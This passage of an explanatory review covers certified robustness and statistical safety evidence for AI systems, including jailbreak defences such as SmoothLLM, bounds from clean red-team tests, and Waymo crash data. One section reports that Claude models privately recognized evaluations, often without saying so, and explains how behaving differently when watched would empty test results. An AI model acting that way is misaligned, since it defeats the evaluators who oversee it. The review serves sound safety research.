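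*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise to some pixels than to others. This stretches the certified region, allowing larger changes where the noise is stronger. For an image with two pixels, noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0, and a lower bound on p of 99%, the region extends 0.58 in one direction and 2.33 in the other, so the largest circle inside it has a radius of 0.58. Hong and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. Comparing such results with earlier ones requires knowing whether "radius" refers to the circle or to some measure of the whole region.

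### Cutting the number of samples

Some methods use fewer samples without weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer samples on easy images and more on ambiguous ones, and others that reuse information from related classifiers. Larger reductions usually require a tradeoff.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy runs with a formula that approximates how noise affects the network's output. Lin and colleagues report that their certificates take nearly ten times less computation, with speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear near the image, which is accurate only when the noise is small. Because the samples come from the approximation rather than the network, the stated confidence doesn't cover errors in the approximation.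 This makes the certificates harder to trust than those based on a direct count of votes, although the paper offers a theoretical justification for them.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the computationally demanding certificate with a quick test that gives a weaker guarantee. For example, the test may check whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary images so that, on average, the test approves a changed label for at most 5% of future inputs. This limit holds for any change within the radius.

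On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the full procedure certified 70% of images, using 2,000 runs of the network for each. The quick test approved 56%, using one run plus 50 to choose the label. If 5% of all answers are both approved and changed, that is nearly 9% of the approved answers. The limit also assumes that the original images come from the same source as the sample, so an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter may succeed more often than the average rate.

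Other shortcuts can make a certificate false. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network isn't confident and count votes only among the rest. Suppose a system discards 90% of the copies, and "cat" gets nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Putting that share of the votes into the usual formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all the copies were kept and labelled "cat", and 1% were kept and labelled something else. Using those two probabilities gives a radius of 0.25.

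The difference arises because a shift in the image can also change how many copies the system discards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example where the mistaken formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the radii this formula gave for a filter that other researchers had released. Counting the discarded copies fixes the problem without extra runs.

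### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. Researchers can check the labels of their test images, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't know the correct labels. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that g labels it "dog", the altered picture can get a certificate for "dog".

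Defenders of certificates have a good answer if they know how much an attacker can change an image. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the system receives an image with a certified radius of 1.16. The original image must lie within that radius, so g gives both images the same label. If the attacker did change the label, the received image has a certified radius of at most 0.5, so the system can reject every image with a radius of 0.5 or less. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees that an attacker with a known limit hasn't changed the label. They add that the label may still be wrong, but in that case g was already wrong on the original image, and certified accuracy on test images counts such errors.

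The dispute is therefore largely about whether real attackers stay within the limit, and they often have no reason to. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it a long way in ℓ2 distance without changing what it shows. Cullen and colleagues also point out that certified radii are often so small that invisible changes can fall outside them, and that these certificates don't address backdoors or model theft.

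Other kinds of noise can certify other sets of inputs, such as texts with words inserted or deleted, but each certificate covers only its own set. A guarantee for one distance measure also converts poorly into a guarantee for another. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 on a 224 by 224 image guarantees the label when all values change at once only if each changes by less than about three-quarters of a step.

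Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other defences. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. They answer the objection that researchers write for specialists who understand the limits by saying that people without that knowledge will also rely on these systems. They want researchers to explain what a given radius means for a particular use and to report time, memory and scope for parallel computing in a comparable way. VNN-COMP does part of this for methods that calculate bounds, but it doesn't include randomized smoothing.

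## What can be proved about a language model?

Researchers have proved robustness claims about small text classifiers, filters that screen prompts, and single layers of GPT-2, an early language model. Nobody has proved that a useful chatbot never gives a harmful answer to any prompt in a realistic set. Most of the closest guarantees cover only attacks that change a few words or characters, so they don't apply to a prompt rewritten from scratch.

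### Word substitutions in small classifiers

In 2019, researchers applied interval propagation to small text classifiers, such as ones that label film reviews positive or negative. The evaluator first lists the permitted substitutes for each word. A review of 20 words with five options for each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. For each position, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words. It then carries these boxes through the network as it would ranges of pixel values. If the right label always has the highest score, the classifier labels all 95 trillion versions correctly.

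The input set here consists of actual sentences, so the guarantee is easy to interpret, but its value depends on the lists of allowed substitutions. "Picture" can replace "film" in most reviews but not in "a roll of film". The lists also leave out any rewording that changes the order or number of words, so the certificate does not cover a new sentence that makes the same point.

### Boxes around whole sentences

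In the safeNLP cases from VNN-COMP, each box surrounds a group of reworded sentences, so the rewordings can differ in length and structure. Ladner and colleagues report that the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the separate step that turns each sentence into 30 numbers.

A box drawn around the embeddings of known rewordings can include points that aren't rewordings and miss some that are. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and two rewordings of a question had embeddings (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7). The smallest box around them also contains (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). Those points might match no sentence, or they might match one with a different meaning, for which the specification requires the wrong label. A good paraphrase that nobody thought of could have the embedding (0.7, 0.7), just outside the box. With 30 numbers, the box has 2³⁰ corners,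 about a billion, and a few dozen rewordings leave nearly all of them empty.

### SmoothLLM and its vote

Smoothing avoids embeddings because it needs only the model's answers to altered text. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies it to chatbots. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, describe three steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
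2. Have the model answer every copy, and have a second program judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

Suppose each of ten copies defeats the attack with probability 0.8. The probability that exactly t copies defeat it is C(10, t) × 0.8ᵗ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵗ, where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. For t from 6 to 10, this gives 0.088, 0.201, 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107, so at least six copies defeat the attack with probability 0.97. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's formula also counts a five-five tie as a success, which raises the probability to 0.99. But voting helps only if each copy is likely to defeat the attack. If each does so with probability 0.4, at least six succeed with probability only 0.17.

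The guarantee therefore depends on the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. SmoothLLM was designed to defend against harmful requests with an attack string attached, and its original certificate assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of that string change. The probability is then the chance that the random changes hit the string at least k times. In one of Kumarappan and Mehrotra's examples, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy has 24 characters changed. On average, ten of the changes fall in the string, and the chance that at least eight do is 86%.

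Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful prompts. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate didn't drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the curve that fitted the results was

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed (this ε is a probability, not a perturbation size). With ε at 5% and k at 8, each copy in the example defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.86, or 0.82.

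The new assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from attacks that the evaluators already have, so the guarantee covers attacks that behave like those, and a new attack may behave differently. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also studied an attack that works through meaning instead of an odd string of characters, and found that it needed a higher k. A rewritten prompt may contain no fragile string. If a model can still read a message with a tenth of its characters wrong, the altered copies may preserve both the harmful request and its disguise.

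### Certificates for changed tokens

Hiding random tokens in copies of a prompt gives a certificate without any assumption about how attacks behave. If a copy hides every token the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original prompt with the same tokens hidden, so the attack can't change the model's answer to it. The certificate depends on how often copies hide all the changed tokens.

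*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to certify detectors, which are language models instructed to say whether a prompt is harmful. In the main test, each token is hidden with probability 10%, so if an attacker changes d tokens, a share 0.1ᵈ of the copies hide all of them. The table shows the share of copies a detector must still flag after the attack if it flagged every copy of the original harmful prompt.

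| Tokens changed | Copies that the detector must still flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

If even one token in a prompt is changed, this method cannot guarantee that the detector will flag a majority of the prompt's copies. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. With that threshold, the method can never guarantee detection when more than four tokens are changed.

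They tested 50 short harmful requests, with a million copies of each and 99% confidence per request. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens when they hid tokens and 2.02 when they replaced them at random. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding averages were 1.82 and 1.54. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero, as expected from the table.

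Because the threshold is low, a harmless prompt sets off the alarm if the detector wrongly flags more than one in 22,000 copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, but they say this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. The low threshold also makes the detector slow to use when it flags few copies. At 0.01%, the lowest rate the guarantee covers, an operator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one flag.

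The radii are small partly because changing a few words can make a short request harmless. Based on Chen and colleagues' annotation, a guarantee that matched the requests' meaning could extend to 2.12 tokens on average, so the GPT-4o result is close to the limit. The limit is higher for longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with 10% of tokens hidden was only 3.9. Hiding 25% of tokens raised it to 6.8.

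Chen and colleagues also certified a Llama-3-8B detector against changes to the later part of a padded prompt, after the first ten tokens. The average certified radius was 6.41 tokens with random replacement, while the attacks in the same paper add 20 tokens. The strongest attack, which had full knowledge of the system, reduced most defences without random noise to nearly 0% robustness on three open models. Defences with noise kept 62% to 88%, but Chen and colleagues regard these figures as far too optimistic because the noise makes failures harder to find. Since no certificate reaches 20 tokens, the true figures could be much lower.

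All these certificates concern the detector's decision. The same mathematics could in principle certify that the language model's answer is safe, given a perfect judge of safety, but Chen and colleagues say this may remain difficult in practice.

### A radius that is too large

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies token hiding to a language model's decision to refuse or comply. Every copy keeps the fixed template around the user's message and a random selection of the message's tokens. Ordinary models handle such fragments badly, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on them. In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of one class of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These test results do not depend on whether the certificate is correct.

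The certificate uses a condition that is too weak. Let p be the lower bound on the share of copies on which the model refuses, and let s be the share of copies in which none of the changed tokens is visible. An attacker can affect at most a share 1 − s of the copies, so p − (1 − s) must be above one half for refusals to remain the majority. When the only outcomes are refusal and compliance, the printed condition requires only that p − (1 − s) be above zero, which guarantees some refusals but not a majority.

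Suppose a message has 100 tokens, each copy shows 20 of them, and the model refuses on all of 1,000 copies. At 99.9% confidence, the printed condition gives a radius of 19 tokens, while the correct one gives 3. A model that refuses unless a particular word is visible shows why 19 is wrong. If the attacker puts that word in four places, about 60% of the copies show it, and the majority switches to compliance.

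Even with the right condition, token hiding can't cover a complete rewrite. If the attacker changes every token, any token left visible in a copy is one the attacker wrote. A paraphrase often changes most of the tokens while keeping the request the same.

### Conversations with several turns

An attacker can also spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. If each turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, then all n turns stay safe with probability at least pⁿ. If p is 95%, the bound is about 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20.

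Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They represent the conversation so far as a point in an embedding space and define its safety margin as the distance to the nearest unsafe point. They then look for a probability β that a turn leaves the conversation safe with most of its margin intact. The new bound is βⁿ, which they say is better whenever β exceeds p.

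By definition, however, β can't be greater than p. Both are worst cases over the same conversations and permitted messages, and a conversation can't be more likely to stay safe with most of its margin than to stay safe at all. The estimate of β can exceed the estimate of p only if the estimate of p is more pessimistic. Liu and colleagues estimate β from samples, but the definition requires it to hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker. They also derive a value for β from assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, but acknowledge that this value is zero in many practical settings.

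Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on conversations of 5 to 20 turns. The certificate covers conversations in which each message differs from a reference message by at most five characters. When attacks led the conversation gradually towards harm, the models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the calculated bound. This is consistent with the bound but doesn't confirm it, since a better attack might have done more damage. The researchers say that the formal guarantee doesn't cover these attacks, because they change the meaning of messages and not just a few characters.

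### Bounds inside GPT-2

Some researchers study a model's internal parts rather than its answers. An attention head is a component that determines how much information each token takes from the others by assigning weights that add up to 1. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove properties of these weights, for example, that a head always gives the most weight to the same token.

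Their method builds on zonotopes. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that share one of these numbers rise and fall together, and a separate interval for each quantity can't represent this link. Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible version that also includes products and constraints.

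The constraint that the weights add up to 1 can decide whether a proof succeeds. In one example, the weight on the first token lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and on the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight.

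Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified two heads in its first layer that detect repeated tokens. With a perturbation size of 0.0005 in the embeddings, Zhang's team could certify that one head kept its main target on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. The two heads had seemed to do the same job, and inspecting single prompts had not revealed this difference.

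But these results don't cover changes to the words in a prompt. Even at perturbation sizes of 0.001 to 0.002, the box reaches only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest prompt with one token replaced, so it contains no other prompt of the same length.

The proofs for deeper layers are also weaker than those for the first, because they include an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for inputs that contradict the certificates found none in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size, but the sampled estimate could still be too low. On a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input, while a search for failures found none in 90.9% of cases.

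*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make it easier to verify. It replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model around it. The resulting circuit has three connections and provably matches a reference program on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Removing any of the connections breaks it. The paper states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2. Running the model on all 1,280 prompts would also establish the match, but the proofs additionally show that the circuit tolerates small continuous changes.

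### Translation into an automaton

Another approach is to translate a model into a form that is easier to analyse, such as a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. To score a string, it multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results. Computer scientists already have methods for comparing and simplifying automata.

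Agarwal and colleagues start from a transformer with a single attention layer. For a given final token, a program can compute attention one token at a time by keeping two running totals, and they approximate that program with a weighted automaton. The approximation needs a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

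The paper also gives a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of some automaton. Passing the test would support conclusions about the model's overall distribution, but a rare harmful output would hardly affect the result. Agarwal and colleagues present the translation as a theoretical link between transformers and automata, and it does not prove anything about the safety of a trained chatbot.

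### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof of how well it performs. Gross and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 with tiny transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Their basic model had one layer and one attention head, and read four numbers from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all.

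According to the explanation of the model, the head gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A shorter proof can use this by grouping inputs by their largest and next-largest numbers, which gives at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 groups. For each group, the proof uses the model's weights to calculate how much attention could go to the wrong numbers and whether the right answer would still get the highest score. If it would, the proof counts every input in the group as correct. The share of inputs in such groups is a lower bound on average accuracy.

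The proof is valid even if the explanation is imperfect. If the explanation misses something important, more groups fail the check and the bound is lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also found that the main obstacle to proving tight bounds for larger models is that each part of a network deviates from the explanation in small, patternless ways. A short proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, and these allowances add up.

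Compact proofs guarantee average-case performance, so they don't rule out a failure on a particular input. They also need a task with a precise right answer, which open-ended conversation lacks.

### Explanations that change with the wording

Explanations of larger models usually rely on a replacement network, a second network trained to imitate one part of the model with only a few units active at a time. Researchers label each unit, called a feature, by looking at the text that activates it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that these explanations can change even when the meaning of the text stays the same. In the paper's example, the main features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but when one word is replaced with a synonym, the main features describe workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by reading the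 features would block the first sentence and allow the second.

Ladner and Althoff tested replacement networks for five model families, from GPT-2 to a model with about 2 billion parameters. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. In the most affected layer of each model, roughly 8 to 16 of those features remained in the top 20 after they replaced one word with a synonym. When they had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, 2 to 11 remained.

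They then used a verifier to find how many of the 20 features were guaranteed to survive any permitted combination of synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, the number was only 2 or 3. Training the replacement network with verification in mind lowered the proven upper limit on its imitation error by about 90%, but hardly increased the number of features that provably survived.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the tests that substituted a single synonym, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too. The proofs also cover one layer at a time. The verifiers can't yet carry a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build the set for each layer from examples. That set may leave out states that other permitted wordings would produce.

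## What does a test with no failures prove?

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the queries it receives. The chance that it gets through n independent test queries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees a clean test can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. After 50 operations without a complication, for example, the complication rate could still be as high as 6%.

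The same reasoning covers other confidence levels and tests with a few failures. At 99% confidence, the bound after a test with no failures is 4.6/n. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 7.8/n after three.

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a service that answers a million queries a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million trials with no failures.

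The figure of 300 is an upper limit, so it makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in later calculations to be cautious can backfire, and recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects what people already know about the failure rate. Distributions meant to express ignorance can give different forecasts. After 10,000 clean trials, starting from a distribution in which all failure rates are equally likely gives a forecast of 100 failures a day, while starting from the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 50.

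### How rare a failure can a benchmark rule out?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight safety test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Kaur measures a test with no failures by how far it shifts the odds between two hypotheses, such as harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The table uses a benchmark of 520 prompts, the same size as the widely used AdvBench.

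| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts produce no harm | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Current benchmarks are therefore large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would, because a 1% rate would produce about five. But if the requirement is that a model can't do something at all, one reproduced failure shows that the model doesn't meet it, and no clean test can prove that it does.

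The design of a test can matter more than its size. Suppose a procedure brings out the harm with probability q₁ if the model is unsafe and q₀ if its risk is acceptable. A clean result then shifts the odds towards acceptable risk by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one clean run shifts the odds ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 85% instead, the factor is only 1.5, because the procedure usually brings out the harm in both kinds of model.

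A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a clean result convincing. Evaluators can measure q₁ by running the procedure on a model known to have the problem, but Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the measurement. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

### What counts as a trial?

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that their inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use, and that the judge recognizes every failure. The judge's errors are the easiest to correct for. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 300 failures a day to 375.

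Repeated runs of the same scenario are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 1,000 scenarios run ten times each. If every scenario always gives the same result, the evaluator has only 1,000 trials, and the bound rises to 3,000 failures a day. If the runs agree only partly, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.1, the 10,000 trials are worth about 5,300, and the bound is about 570 failures a day. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its evaluation method wrongly flagged none of 20 system components, which puts the error rate below 13.9%. Counting 54 combinations of component and operating regime would lower the bound to 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

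Repeating a prompt is still useful for measuring how reliably a model handles it. Five answers without a failure show only that the risk of failure on that prompt is below 45%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which 277 prompts produced no failure in the first five answers, but 21 of them failed in later answers.

Readers can seldom make these corrections themselves. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

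The assumption about the distribution is harder to fix. If a model fails only on a kind of input that is common in use but almost absent from the test, a test with no failures sets no useful limit on failures in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

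### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare and well recorded, so the rule suits driving well. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. They would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

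A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which a fleet as safe as human drivers would have 96 deaths. Because injuries are much more common, about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and blamed most of them on other drivers. In one, a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The collision threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died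 in hospital. The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, which means Waymo's mileage doesn't yet pass the test for deaths.

The evidence on less extreme outcomes is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the 95% upper limit for 3 observed crashes is only 7.8. In three areas Waymo had no such crashes at all, and the rule of three shows how much each clean record is worth:

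| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists each of these as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles, the record shows that the cars are much safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so zero could easily be luck.

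A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. For the second figure, the researchers had to decide what counted as a failure, because companies had been required to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. They judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving several companies' vehicles were serious enough for a typical driver to report.

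Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but similar incidents in May had already led to corrections that didn't solve the problem. Millions of safe miles on city streets couldn't have put a bound on this failure, because city streets contain no freeway construction zones.

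The cars' software also keeps changing. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars covered about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, a single version of the software would take about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Experience with earlier versions is still relevant, but how much depends on what changed, which can't be determined from the mileage.

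### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is one failure in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. At that rate, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take about 342 years of the same testing without a failure.

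Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to avoid so much testing. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to show up.

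A second approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a tiny number, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take an impractical amount of testing.

They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure falls to 1.3 years. Language models can also be tested faster than they are used, because evaluators can run many copies at once. Three million queries without a failure, enough for a bound of one in a million, are practical for some tests. A bound of one in a billion takes 3 billion queries and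 a judge that almost never misses a failure. Estimating rates below 1/n with fewer queries requires further assumptions about how failures are distributed.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of measuring a failure rate, an evaluator can choose one in advance and let the model give less specific answers until it meets the target. Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, does this by returning a set of possible answers. For a classifier whose sets should contain the right label 90% of the time, the steps could be:

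1. Collect 999 labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
3. Find the 900th-lowest score.
4. For a new input, calculate the same score for every possible label and return all the labels that score no higher than this.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. In general, for n examples and an allowed failure rate α, the cutoff is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This guarantee holds for any sample size and any model, although a poor model will return large sets.

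The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible samples of examples. If nine-tenths of inputs were easy, it would hold even if the sets contained the right label for 98% of easy inputs and only 18% of hard ones. Someone who can choose the inputs could then make the classifier fail 82% of the time by picking hard ones. Calibrating separately for each group gives each group its own guarantee, but the evaluator has to name the groups and collect enough examples from all of them. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input unless its sets are usually too large to be useful.

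### Models that recognize a test

A random sample of realistic queries can still mislead if the model recognizes the test and changes its behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Clear signs appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, and in most of those the model's output didn't mention the possibility.

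Later cards from 2026 describe the same problem. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 produces statements about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

These rates don't show how much the models' behaviour changed. Suppose a model recognizes a random 29% of test queries and never fails on those. Then 10,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 7,100, and the bound rises from 300 failures a day to about 420. The problem is much worse if the model recognizes exactly the queries on which it would otherwise fail, such as staged opportunities to cheat. Then the clean trials provide no evidence about those failures, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

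Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators now have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in real use. Anthropic considered the 29% rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably good understanding of Mythos Preview's behaviour in unusual cases. That may be right, but it is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence and doesn't provide a confidence bound. Trying the test on a model known to be unsafe doesn't settle the question either because, as Kaur points out, the test may catch that model and still miss one that behaves differently when it suspects an evaluation.

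## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a test of 500 answers contains 0.05 failures on average, so it will almost always contain none. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, which is 60 times the true rate. An evaluator who can't collect more answers can make failures artificially common and then correct for that, or infer their probability from near misses or from the model's internals. These methods give estimates rather than guarantees because they rest on assumptions that the samples can't confirm.

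### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives output x, let q(x) be the probability of x under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P(failure) = E[h(x)], with x drawn from p
= E[h(x) · p(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from q.

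The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for the change of distribution, but only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the model can produce.

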